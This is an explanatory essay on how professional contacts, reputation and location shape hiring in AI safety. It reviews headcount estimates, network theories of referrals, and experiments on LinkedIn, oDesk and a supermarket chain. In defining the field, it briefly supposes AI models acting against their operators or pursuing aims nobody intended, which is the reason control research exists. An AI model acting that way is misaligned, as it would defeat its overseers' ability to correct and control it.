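# Professional networks, reputation and location in AI safety careers

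## The AI safety job market and the role of contacts, reputation and place

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend or because people misuse it. A few researchers took up the subject in the 2000s, and it has since become an occupation, though still a small one, with its own employers, training programmes and job boards. Many of its jobs go to people whom someone at the employer already knows, and many are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Someone who has a strong degree and good work to show, but has no contacts in the field and lives elsewhere, has reason to wonder how much those qualifications will help them get a job.

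### The work and who pays for it

Technical researchers try to train models toward safe goals, test them for dangerous abilities (evaluations), study how neural networks arrive at their outputs (interpretability), and build monitoring and restrictions meant to work even if a model acts against its operators (control). People in governance write companies' safety policies, draft auditing standards and liability rules, and study how states might regulate computing hardware or reach agreements with one another. This outline follows *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and supplied much of AI safety's early staff and money. Technical and governance work also need managers, operations staff, people who run training programmes,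 and grantmakers.

The most visible employers are the companies that build the leading models. In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Non-profits are more numerous and much smaller. Redwood Research does technical work, METR tests what models can do, GovAI studies policy, and MATS, a selective fellowship, pairs new researchers with established mentors. University groups usually consist of one professor and a handful of students and postdocs. Since 2023, governments have set up their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. Funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) employ few people but pay for many of the jobs at non-profits.

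People move between these kinds of employer. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. According to the institute, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes OpenAI and Google alumni throughout the institute's staff. A hiring manager in government may therefore have worked with an applicant's current boss, and a person's reputation at one employer can follow them to the next.

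### How many people do it

The most detailed public count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), is now more than a year old. It estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and guessed what share of staff at the non-technical ones worked on AI safety. The technical count was 604 people at 67 active organisations, an average of nine each. Employers of that size seldom have a recruiting department, so staff mostly choose their own new colleagues.

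Earlier estimates show how uncertain such figures are. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, put the total at about 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. Hilton combined three methods, which gave average estimates of 196, 267 and 580 for technical staff alone. Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles such as operations, with a much wider interval, from 2 to 2,357.

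No full count seems to have appeared since McAleese's. 80,000 Hours considers 1,100 a likely undercount and guesses that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, not all of them on systems that might seek power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number working on misalignment (systems with aims nobody intended) is in the thousands and not the tens of thousands, and mentions newer, unpublished estimates that were commissioned. These are guesses by people who know the organisations well. If the yearly growth that McAleese found (21% for technical staff, about 30% for the rest) continued, the same method would have given roughly 1,400 by autumn 2026. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) relays a Ukrainian news site's report of LinkedIn data in which AI safety vacancies rose 91% in twelve months, but the examples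 include child-safety policy posts at Google and Anthropic, which is different work, so the figure is of limited help.

Readers suggested several corrections to McAleese's count. A staff member at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and noted that the count left out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research without calling it that. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there should have been included. McAleese's figures for the large employers also look too low. He gave the AI Security Institute 50 technical staff, and the institute now reports more than 100. He counted 85 technical staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together, fewer than the 95 roles those companies had open on the job board in November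 2026, although the 95 include policy and security posts.

Publication records suggest a much wider field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language papers on AI safety by institution. In ETO's *ai safety* figures for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 papers, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588, yet Tsinghua does not appear on McAleese's technical list. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the field is defined. ETO's *how we define ai safety tools* explains that there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety, so ETO had to write its own.

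Where people draw the boundary of AI safety also depends on whom they work with. AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination by automated systems, is a neighbouring field that safety headcounts mostly omit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that over 80% of collaborations are within one field, and that a small number of authors provide most of the links between the two. A researcher from the ethics side could therefore be well qualified for a safety job but unknown to everyone who might offer it.

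The narrower group, the one thousand to several thousand people at organisations that call themselves AI safety employers, is the relevant one for questions about contacts and reputation. A computer science department in Beijing or Pittsburgh presumably hires much as other departments do. In the narrower group, two people with the same specialism probably have an acquaintance in common. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, as saying that "the AI universe is a very small one". He was explaining why proposed independent auditors of AI companies will struggle to find staff.

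### Knowing people, being known, being nearby

Career capital is the skills, track record, contacts, reputation and location that improve a person's later job options. A CV is supposed to show skills and track record. Contacts, reputation and location are easy to confuse because the same people often have all three, but a person can have any one of them without the others.

Contacts are people one can write to and expect an answer from. A doctoral student who once shared an office with someone now at Redwood Research can ask what the team is looking for and whether it plans to hire. This can be useful even if the former office-mate does not think highly of the student.

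Reputation is what people, including strangers, believe about someone's ability or character. Suppose an engineer in Nairobi publishes a tool for testing models and several companies adopt it. A hiring manager in London will then recognise the engineer's name on an application. Reputation appears to matter a good deal in AI safety. Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community as ethnographers in 2024, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found close-knit networks and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

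Location means where a person lives. A hub is a city or region where many AI safety employers, funders and researchers are close together. The main hubs are the Bay Area and London, though governance jobs also cluster in capitals such as Washington and Brussels. Someone who moved to Berkeley last week can attend a talk tomorrow evening or work a trial week in an office without booking a flight, even if they have no friends there and no publications.

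Contacts, reputation and place each lead to the others. People who live in a hub meet others in the field, who form opinions of them, and a good reputation brings invitations to visit or move. When a well-regarded Berkeley researcher with many friends in the field gets a job, it is usually impossible to tell from that case alone which advantage was responsible. The practical advice still depends heavily on which one matters. An engineer in Nairobi should keep publishing if reputation counts most, but should consider moving, at considerable cost, if employers mostly hire people they run into.

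### Two ways into a job

In an open round, the employer advertises publicly and anyone may apply. A typical example is the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a London post listed on a public job board with a closing date of 30 August 2026. In a closed round, the employer considers only people it already knows of or has invited. In a referral, someone the employer knows recommends a candidate, usually before or alongside an application. Referrals can occur in either kind of round.

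Ruth, an invented candidate, is a software engineer in Leeds who sees an advertisement for a job testing AI models at a London non-profit. She sends a CV and answers some written questions. Somebody at the non-profit spends a few minutes on her application and passes her to a timed work test, which a researcher marks without seeing her name. She then has two interviews and a paid trial week, and the non-profit calls her referees before making her an offer.

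Anyone could have applied, but contacts could have helped at almost every stage. A friend in the field might have told Ruth about the post before it was advertised, or explained that the team cares much more about careful experiments than about the machine learning theory in the job description. A referral might have got her application read properly rather than skimmed. On the anonymous test, a friend could have done little more than describe the format. At the reference stage, the employer may trust a referee it knows over one it doesn't, and may phone someone Ruth never named. Living in Leeds is also a disadvantage, since she has to find a room in London for the trial week.

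Owen, also invented, is a postdoctoral researcher. A team leader at an AI company has the budget to hire one more person but little time to supervise a beginner, so the leader asks five colleagues whom they would most like to work with. Three mention Owen, who wrote a paper with one of them and gave a talk that the other two attended. The team leader messages him, and after an hour's conversation and two days of joint work at the office, he receives an offer. The company never advertised the job, so Ruth did not hear about it.

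Owen still had to do well in those two days, or the company would have gone to the next name on its list. The closed round only limited who could be assessed. A contact put Owen on the list, but reputation can do the same for someone who knows nobody at the company, if enough people there have read their work. A degree alone would not have put anyone on it.

Hiring often combines open advertising with personal invitations. An employer may advertise a job and also write to six people urging them to apply. Anyone can apply, but those six start with an advantage that the other applicants cannot see.

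### Information or rationing

There are two ways to interpret what happened to Owen. One is that his colleagues had watched him work, so their recommendation gave the company accurate information about his ability that no CV contains. The other is that they happened to have met him, and the company passed over people without such contacts who would have done the job as well or better.

The case for the information reading has probably become stronger as written applications have become easier to produce. In *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, Burleigh (2026) reported that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, thinks candidates who polish their applications with AI now "look pretty similar" and that employers find it harder to tell who can do the work. Shapero was describing the general labour market, and his company sells hiring tools, but his reasoning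 should carry over to AI safety, where applicants probably use AI more than most. If employers learn less from a written application than they used to, the opinion of someone who has seen the candidate work is worth more by comparison.

Both readings can be right about the same hiring round, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 20 of them could do it well, and the employer has time for 20 interviews. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the employer cannot tell from the written applications who is capable. An employer who chose interviewees at random would meet one capable person on average. Now suppose 10 applicants have referrals and 4 of them are capable. An employer who interviews all 10 and fills the other 10 places at random will meet 4.4 capable people on average, a large improvement for no extra effort. But on average, fewer than one of the 16 capable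 people who applied without a referral will get an interview.

If the referrals are worthless, so that the 10 referred applicants are no better than the others, the same policy brings the employer back to one capable person. Applicants without referrals have about a 1 in 39 chance of an interview whether or not the referrals are useful, compared with 1 in 20 if nobody had a referral. Knowing that referred candidates get more interviews is therefore not enough to tell whether referrals are useful. That requires evidence on how referred candidates perform when someone who does not know about the referral assesses their work.

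## Theories of why jobs travel through acquaintances

Some theories of hiring through contacts hold that acquaintances tell candidates about jobs, and others that they tell employers about candidates. If acquaintances only spread word of vacancies, the people they help should be no more able than other candidates, and their advantage should disappear once every candidate has seen the advertisement. If acquaintances give employers accurate information about ability, referred candidates should also do better in blind assessments.

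### News that close friends do not have

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, measured the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how intense and intimate their relationship is, and how many favours they do each other. A weak tie is an acquaintance rather than a close friend or colleague.

Suppose Anna is close to both Ben and Chloe. Ben and Chloe will probably meet, since both spend so much time with Anna, and they will probably get on, since close friends tend to be alike. Anna should therefore rarely have two close friends who are strangers to each other. Granovetter simplified his argument by assuming that this never happens.

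A tie is a bridge if it is the only route by which news can pass between two people. Anna's friendship with Ben cannot be a bridge, because news can also go from Anna to Chloe to Ben. The same is true of any close friendship, unless neither friend has another close friend. Bridges must therefore be weak ties. In a large network, few ties are the only route between two people, but the same logic applies to ties that make the route much shorter. Close friends may be more eager to help with a job search, but they mostly know about the same vacancies as the job seeker.

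Granovetter checked this against interviews with professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Among 54 who had found the job through a contact, 17% had been seeing that person at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. News of the job had also usually passed through few people. In 39% of cases the job changer already knew the employer, and in another 45% one person stood between them. The few who heard through longer chains tended to be young and at risk of unemployment, and their contacts were much less likely to have used influence for them.

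This evidence is thin for such a famous theory. In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, Watts calls Granovetter's paper almost entirely qualitative. The interviews covered only people who had found jobs, so they cannot show how often acquaintances failed to help. Most people also have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances could supply most job news even if each one were less useful than a friend. Granovetter acknowledged this objection but considered it inconclusive, since nobody knew how many acquaintances people had. Researchers first tested the theory properly through experiments on LinkedIn.

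### Employers who hire their good workers' friends

Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, modelled what an employer can learn from a referral. Casella and Hanaki (2008), in *Information channels in labor markets*, set out a simplified version in which half of all workers are productive. Employers cannot tell which ones before hiring, but each employer knows how good its current worker is. Each young worker knows one older worker, and more often than not the two are of the same type.

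Suppose that 80% of the time, a worker and the person they recommend are either both productive or both unproductive. An employer with a productive worker asks that worker for a recommendation, and gets a productive recruit 80% of the time instead of 50%. An employer with an unproductive worker would get a productive recruit only 20% of the time by asking, so it hires openly. Some good candidates get no referral, because some older workers know several young ones and can pass on only one offer. Under Casella and Hanaki's formulas, about 51% of productive young workers find a job by referral, against 13% of unproductive ones. About 36% of the people left for open hiring are productive.

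Referrals remove many of the good candidates from the pool of open applicants, which lowers the pool's average quality. A productive person whose older contacts don't lead to a referral ends up in that pool, and employers judge her by its average.

Employers may keep hiring through referrals even when workers can signal their ability with a qualification. Casella and Hanaki let workers without a referral pay to take an exam that productive workers are more likely to pass, and found that employers still hired through referrals in the great majority of cases. Unless the exam is extremely accurate, it has to be expensive to deter unproductive workers. A worker with a referral avoids that expense and will accept lower pay, so the employer saves money by using the referral. In some cases employers preferred referrals even though referred recruits were more likely than average to be unproductive.

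Saving on pay probably matters less in AI safety, where employers worry more about quality than about salaries. But recommendations still save time, because an employer can get one with a single phone call, while an unpaid research project can take a candidate months.

### A worked example with noisy evidence

Real candidates vary in quality by degree, and employers have some evidence about all of them, but that evidence is more accurate for some than for others. The numbers here are illustrative. As before, Ruth has no contacts in the field, while people at the employer know Owen's work.

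Suppose candidates' ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the employer hires anyone whose expected ability, given the evidence, is at least 1. The employer has only an interview score for Ruth, which equals her true ability plus a random error with standard deviation 1. For Owen, it has a reference from someone whose judgement it trusts, with an error whose standard deviation is only 0.5.

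A very high score is usually partly luck, so an employer should shrink both scores towards the average candidate's, and shrink the noisier one more. The correct weight on a score is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and error. This is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the interview and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for the reference. Ruth therefore needs an interview score of 2.0 to reach an expected ability of 1, while Owen needs a reference score of only 1.25.

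If Ruth and Owen both truly stand at 1.5, they are better than about 93% of candidates and well above the bar. Ruth will still fail unless her interview rates her at least 0.5 too high, which happens about 31% of the time. Owen will pass unless his reference rates him more than 0.25 too low, so he passes about 69% of the time.

| True ability | Chance of passing on an interview | Chance of passing on a trusted reference |
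|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 93% |

Accurate evidence also puts weak insiders at a disadvantage. If Owen and Ruth are both of average ability, his chance is about a quarter of hers, because a trusted referee seldom mistakes an average colleague for an excellent one. An average insider like Owen would do better to apply where nobody knows him.

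The employer in this example has no prejudice against outsiders and applies the same standard to everyone. Yet if insiders and outsiders are large groups with the same distribution of ability, about 13% of insiders will pass and only 8% of outsiders. The insiders who pass will also have slightly higher average ability than the outsiders who pass (1.45 compared with 1.32). A company that compared its recruits would correctly conclude that those who came through referrals were better on average, but it would be wrong to infer that insiders are more able as a group.

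Insiders also have the advantage only when the employer is selective. If it accepted anyone with an expected ability above −1, about 92% of outsiders and 87% of insiders would pass, because vague evidence about outsiders would give the employer little reason to reject them. For a selective job, the obvious remedy is better evidence about outsiders. A work test as accurate as Owen's reference would give Ruth the same 69% chance as him. Owen's reference would be worthless if his referee praised every friend equally.

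### Inequality between equally able groups

Even if employers learned nothing from contacts, groups of equal ability could end up with different employment rates. Calvó-Armengol and Jackson (2004), in *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality*, modelled a labour market in which all workers and all jobs are identical. Each period, which they suggest thinking of as a week, everyone has a 10% chance of hearing about a job, and each employed person has a 1.5% chance of losing theirs. Unemployed people take any job they hear about, while employed people pass the news to an unemployed acquaintance. Someone with no acquaintances is unemployed 13.2% of the time. Having one acquaintance cuts that to 8.3%, and each additional acquaintance reduces it by a smaller amount.

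Calvó-Armengol and Jackson then let people in their model quit the job market for good if their expected earnings would not cover the cost of staying in it, such as keeping up their skills. In a group of four who all know one another, 26% quit if everyone starts with a job, and 93% if everyone starts without one. About 22 percentage points of that 93% quit only because others' quitting left them with fewer people to hear job news from. The figures depend on the costs they chose, but they also proved that, in general, a group with a worse start ends up with at least as many dropouts and no better job prospects. This is one form of cumulative advantage, in which an early success makes later ones more likely.

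In AI safety, quitting would usually mean going back to an ordinary software or policy job. A few interested engineers in a city with no AI safety employers would resemble the group that starts without jobs. However, the model leaves out public job boards, which give everyone the same news of openings.

In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) also gave referrals a screening role. In their model, each employer's retiring worker recommends one younger person, usually from their own social group. The employer can see how good that person is, and either hires them or picks someone at random from everyone still looking. If one group holds more than its share of the jobs, its younger members get more of the referrals, and so more of the next generation's jobs.

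In this model, a referral gives an employer an extra chance to find someone good, and a second referral for the same person adds nothing to the search. In an invented example, ten employers are hiring from 20 people, 10 of whom are able. Without referrals, they choose at random and hire 5 able people on average. If ten referrals go to ten different people, about 5 of those prove able and get hired. The other employers choose at random from everyone not yet hired, which brings the total to about 6.7. If the ten referrals go to only five people, two each, the total is about 5.7.

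In this model, referrals therefore raise productivity, but concentrating them on a few people wastes part of the gain. Only people with two referrals benefit, because employers bid against each other for them.

People without referrals are at a further disadvantage because they share the open pool with people whom employers have already seen and rejected. In Montgomery's model, this pool is worse partly because less able people are less likely to have a referral. Bolte and colleagues show that the pool gets worse even if people with and without referrals start out equally able. They suggest that job platforms tell employers which applicants have already had a chance through a referral, so that employers stop treating unknown applicants like rejected ones.

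### Closed circles and bridges between them

*Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) offers one reason for an employer to believe a reference. In a closed network, where everybody knows everybody else, people notice bad behaviour and can punish it together. One of Coleman's examples was the rotating credit association, whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it. Someone who gets the money early could disappear with it, so the arrangement works only among people who can trust one another. Similarly, a referee who oversells a weak friend in a closed network will soon be found out, and their next recommendation will count for less. This threat could keep the error in Owen's reference small.

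Such trust can fail. Coleman also used the wholesale diamond market as an example, but Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* describes how merchants' trust in one another and confidence in the industry's private arbitration have since eroded. Burt's *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital* says closed networks are associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust. A bad reputation would then be hard to escape, even if it was undeserved.

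Burt thinks people gain more from linking groups that have little contact with each other. He compares two people, James and Robert, who each have six close ties and one weak one. James's contacts all belong to one group, so they mostly tell him the same things. Robert's contacts are spread across three groups, so he hears more, hears it earlier, and comes to mind when people in any of the three need someone. Robert's most valuable links are close ones, which illustrates Burt's view that a tie's value depends on which groups it connects rather than on its weakness.

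Burt studied five sets of managers and staff at large firms. People with contacts in separate groups did better on his measures, which included evaluations, promotion and pay. Among 170 senior men at an electronics manufacturer, for example, those with such contacts tended to reach their rank younger than other men with similar backgrounds. In most of the five sets, though, Burt measured contacts and success at the same time, so success may have brought the contacts. The exception was a financial firm, where the data on contacts came five months before the bonuses. Everyone studied already had a job, so the findings provide little evidence about how an outsider gets a first one.

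Burt reconciles the two ideas by separating a team's internal ties from its external ones. A team does best if its members work closely together and each also knows different people outside the team. An employer that follows this advice would want to hire some people its staff don't already know.

### What to expect in a small, fast-growing field

Established AI safety researchers should hear about most vacancies quickly even without new acquaintances. By Granovetter's reasoning, a new acquaintance in the field is worth much more to an outsider, who may have no other bridge to it. Granovetter also expected people who change jobs within a small specialism to create weak ties between workplaces, and thought that maintaining such ties might be the most important result of professional meetings.

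Rapid growth should weaken Montgomery's effect. In that model, the open pool is poor because employers have already hired many of the good people from a fixed population through referrals. If able people keep arriving from other fields and nobody in AI safety knows them, the pool will contain more talent than employers used to hiring through friends may assume. The noisy-signal example suggests that these employers will also have trouble recognising that talent, because they don't know the newcomers' referees. Accurate work tests should therefore be most valuable when a field is growing fast.

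In Calvó-Armengol and Jackson's model, dropping out spreads more easily in small groups than large ones, so a local AI safety group of four or five people may collapse after one or two give up. Bolte and colleagues' model predicts waste if senior people keep recommending the same few candidates. One sign of this would be that some candidates have several offers while others with equally good work tests have none.

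Coleman's mechanism should work less well as the field grows. Thirty people form 435 pairs, and most of them can know each other, but the 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count form about 600,000 pairs. A shared view of who is reliable may then survive only in smaller circles, such as one city's researchers or one year's fellows, and someone with an excellent reputation in London could be unknown in Berkeley. Burt would expect the largest rewards to go to people who link those circles, or who link AI safety to AI ethics. Work in AI safety also often changes significantly. *Trapped in Your Own Net* explains that the two theories make opposite predictions about how well people with close-knit contacts will adapt their networks when that happens.

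## Experiments and company records on referrals in other labour markets

People who get jobs through contacts may be more experienced, more sociable or better at the work than other applicants, so comparing the two groups does not show what effect the contact had. Several research teams avoided this problem by running experiments with LinkedIn members, online freelancers, supermarket staff and casual workers. None of the experiments took place in AI safety.

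### Random changes to LinkedIn's suggestions

Wang and Uzzi (2022) describe the LinkedIn experiments as the first causal test of Granovetter's theory of weak ties. Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of the algorithm that suggests people they may know. Some versions led members to add more people with whom they shared few connections, and others led them to add more people with whom they shared many. Researchers from the company and three universities analysed the results afterwards. The 2015 experiment covered more than 4 million members, nearly all in the United States. The 2019 experiments covered more than 16 million members worldwide, who made about 2 billion new connections.

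The researchers measured the strength of a tie partly by how much two people's networks overlapped. If two members have *D*₁ and *D*₂ connections and share *M* of them, the strength of their tie is *M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2). Two people with 200 connections each, 10 of them shared, would score 10/388, or about 2.6%. As a separate measure, the researchers counted the messages the two people sent each other. They credited a connection with a member's new job if the connection was already working at the company a year before the member joined, and the two had been linked for at least a year. They did not check whether the connection had mentioned the vacancy or recommended the member.

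In the raw data, strong ties were associated with more jobs. That could be because people with many mutual friends tend to do similar work in the same city, and would often end up at the same companies anyway. The researchers therefore looked only at differences in people's connections caused by the random changes, a method called instrumental variables, and the result reversed. A new connection was more likely to lead to a job if the pair had some friends in common, but the likelihood fell beyond about ten mutual friends. Connections who rarely exchanged messages were the most useful. The chance that any one new connection would lead to a job was still well under 1%.

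The value of weak ties also depended on the industry. In industries that use a lot of software, or whose work suits machine learning or can be done remotely, new weak ties led to more job applications than new strong ties did. Strong ties led to more applications in industries that use little software. AI safety belongs in the first group. But this comparison covers only applications, because too little time had passed since the 2019 experiments to see who got jobs.

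The figure of ten mutual friends may not apply to AI safety, where two established researchers in Berkeley probably share dozens of connections. If an engineer in Nairobi shares two or three connections with a researcher in London, the experiments suggest that a few more would make their link more useful. The experiments do not show whether people who found jobs through weak ties did them well.

### Why company records disagree

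Researchers have usually tested whether employers gain from referrals by comparing the referred and non-referred workers on a company's payroll. *Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) reviews several such studies, and their results conflict. Referred workers performed better at one call centre, while referred bank tellers performed worse than their colleagues. The broadest of these studies, by Burks and colleagues in 2015, covered nine firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to receive an offer and more likely to accept it. Once hired, they stayed longer, but on most measures they performed about as well as other workers.

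Lower turnover among referred workers is the more consistent finding, though researchers disagree about how long it lasts. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, contrasts two studies. In a large European city, the gap in turnover between referred and other workers closed over time, but at a large American financial company it did not. If referred workers stay longer only because the employer knew more about them at the start, the gap should close as the employer gets to know the other workers and the bad matches leave. A lasting gap would suggest that people also like working with their friends.

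Referrals can be informative even when referred and non-referred hires perform equally well. An employer who trusts referrals will take a referred candidate with a mediocre CV but will want an excellent CV from anyone else, and the two groups may perform equally well as a result. Measuring how informative a referral is therefore requires hiring people whom an ordinary employer would turn away.

### Hiring every applicant

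Pallais and Sands ran a hiring experiment in 2013 on oDesk, a freelancing website now called Upwork. They hired experienced workers in the Philippines for low-paid administrative jobs and asked them to recommend others. They then invited the recommended workers and a random sample of workers without a referral to apply, and hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less. Among those invited, 68% of the referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the others, so referrals made recruiting much easier.

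In the first job, 435 workers visited an airline website on six days and answered questions about flights. Some referred workers knew that the person who had recommended them would get daily reports on their work. The researchers also hinted to those referrers that their own promotion might depend on how well the worker did. The other referred workers knew that their referrers would never see the results, yet they submitted their answers on 76% of days, 13 percentage points more than non-referred workers. Monitoring added only about 4 points, which could easily have been chance. Working hard for the referrer's sake therefore explains little of the difference, although it might matter more in jobs that last for years.

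The unmonitored workers might still have felt grateful to their referrers, so four months later Pallais and Sands offered the same people work at what looked like an unrelated company, where their referrers had no role. According to J-PAL's summary of the research, *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, 173 referred and 92 non-referred workers accepted. The task was to answer questions about musicians' Twitter accounts for five days. Referred workers were again more diligent, by 11 points, and about 82% of them applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. The workers' CVs, which listed past earnings, employer ratings and test results, did not explain these gaps.

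The referrals identified people who were more likely to do the work, but not people who would do it more accurately. The researchers counted unanswered questions as wrong, which made non-referred workers look less accurate on the airline task. Dividing the accuracy figures by the submission rates shows that about 86% of the answers non-referred workers submitted were correct, compared with 85% for unmonitored referred workers. The figures for the Twitter task are 50% and 48%. A referral was also a weak predictor of what any individual would do. In the second job, it explained just over 1% of the variation in who submitted work.

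Still, the referrals contained information that a short trial did not. On the last day of the airline job, unmonitored referred workers were 17 percentage points more likely to submit than non-referred workers with similar CVs and similar records over the previous five days.

Some referrers were much better judges than others. Diligent workers tended to recommend diligent people, while the worst fifth of referrers recommended people who did worse than those with no referral. Referrers who knew someone well tended to recommend people who had weaker CVs but performed better than those CVs suggested, although the evidence for this was less firm. This is compatible with the LinkedIn results, because an acquaintance may be more likely to bring news of a job, while a close colleague is better placed to tell the employer what a candidate is like.

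In another experiment, pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public service announcement. Each partner had different instructions, so they needed to talk to each other. Referred workers submitted matching slogans about 34% of the time when paired with a stranger and about 71% of the time when paired with their own referrer. Some of the benefit of hiring a colleague's contact is therefore that the two already work well together, which a stranger with the same ability could not offer on the first day.

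Pallais and Sands also used their data to simulate an ordinary employer trying to hire the more diligent half of the applicants for the airline job.

| What the employer can see | Referred applicants hired | Non-referred applicants hired | Days on which those hired submitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (hires at random) | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| CVs only | 58% | 39% | 78.5% |
| Referrals only | 85% | 0% | 77.5% |
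| CVs and referrals | 79% | 9% | 79.1% |

An employer who looked only at referrals would do almost as well as one who looked only at CVs, without having to read the CVs. But an employer who already has the CVs gains just 0.6 points by also checking for referrals, while the share of non-referred applicants who get a job falls from 39% to 9%. Many of those turned away as a result would have been nearly as good as the people hired instead.

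The simulation also explains the conflicting company records. If the employer saw only the CVs, the referred workers it hired would submit work at a rate 13 percentage points higher than its other hires. If it saw the referrals too, the gap would shrink to 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. In the second case, a researcher with data only on the workers hired might conclude that referrals were worthless.

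### What referrers gain by recommending someone

The oDesk referrers received no money for their recommendations. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) tested paid referrals in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*. They worked with a supermarket chain in eastern Europe that was losing about 60% of its staff each year, and randomly divided its 238 stores into five groups for 13 months. One group had no referral programme. In another, managers told staff about the programme but offered no money. In the other three, a worker could earn €50, €90 or €120 for referring a friend, with most of it payable only if both stayed for five months. The highest bonus was about 40% of a cashier's monthly pay.

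Staff still made few referrals. The stores with no bonus produced none, and at the highest bonus only 5% of new hires came through the programme. In surveys, people described supermarket jobs as unattractive, and workers may not want to recommend such jobs to friends they care about. When the company later extended the programme to its logistics and food production jobs, which people viewed more favourably, referrals made up about three times as large a share of hires.

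Referred recruits were 44% less likely than similar colleagues to leave in any given month. Larger bonuses reduced this advantage, from about 70% at €50 to a little under 40% at the two higher rates, apparently because more money persuaded people to recommend friends who suited the job less well. Recruits who had heard about the job from a friend at the company, but without a formal referral, stayed no longer than anyone else. This fits the distinction between contacts who pass on news and those who recommend someone, although the comparison comes from a small survey.

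The programme's largest effect was on staff who were not involved in referrals. Turnover among all staff fell by about 15%, and it fell by the same amount in the stores with no bonus, where nobody referred anyone. Friebel and colleagues attribute only about 5% of the savings to referred workers staying longer. When asked to explain the rest, 66% of managers and half of the workers chose the answer that employees felt respected or liked having a say in who joined them. They chose from a short list of explanations after the fact, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that turnover fell. The programme cut labour costs by 0.6% if each departure costs the company €250 in administration and training, and by 2.8% if lost productivity brings the cost to €1,150.

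The supermarket data also weakly suggest that people do sometimes work harder for a referrer's sake. In their first five months, referred workers had 41% fewer absences than their colleagues, but after that there was no difference. They may have been trying to keep their jobs until their friend received the bonus. On oDesk, a referrer's only reward was a vague chance of promotion, which may be why monitoring had so little effect there.

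The bonus in the supermarket depended on how long the friend stayed. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, Beaman and Magruder (2012) instead tied some referrers' pay to how well the person they invited performed. They set up a temporary laboratory in Kolkata, India, where people did a cognitive task for pay and could then invite someone they knew to do the same. According to J-PAL, referrers with a large amount at stake were 7 percentage points less likely to invite a relative and 8 percentage points more likely to invite a co-worker. People who had done well themselves could pick others who would do well, but did so only when their pay depended on it. People who had done badly showed little ability to find good performers.

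On oDesk, workers recommended good people without any such payment. The most likely explanation is that they hoped for more work from the same employer and did not want to embarrass themselves. The jobs in Kolkata were casual, so paying for performance may matter most where referrers have no reputation to protect. Employers can also knowingly hire someone as a favour to an employee. Pallais and Sands mention research that found parents' wage growth dropped sharply when their employer hired one of their children, as if the job were part of the parent's pay.

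### People whom nobody recommends

A referrer may know good candidates and still not think of them. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied a company's recruitment drive in Malawi, varying whom applicants could recommend and how they were paid for it. Men named few women when they could recommend anyone, but were able to name qualified women when explicitly asked for one.

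This suggests an easy remedy. If an AI safety employer asks staff to name the best people they know, they will probably name colleagues much like themselves. The employer could also ask each of them for the best candidate who has never worked in the Bay Area or London, or who trained in another field. The supermarket staff also tended to recommend people demographically similar to themselves, so the pattern is not limited to Malawi or to men.

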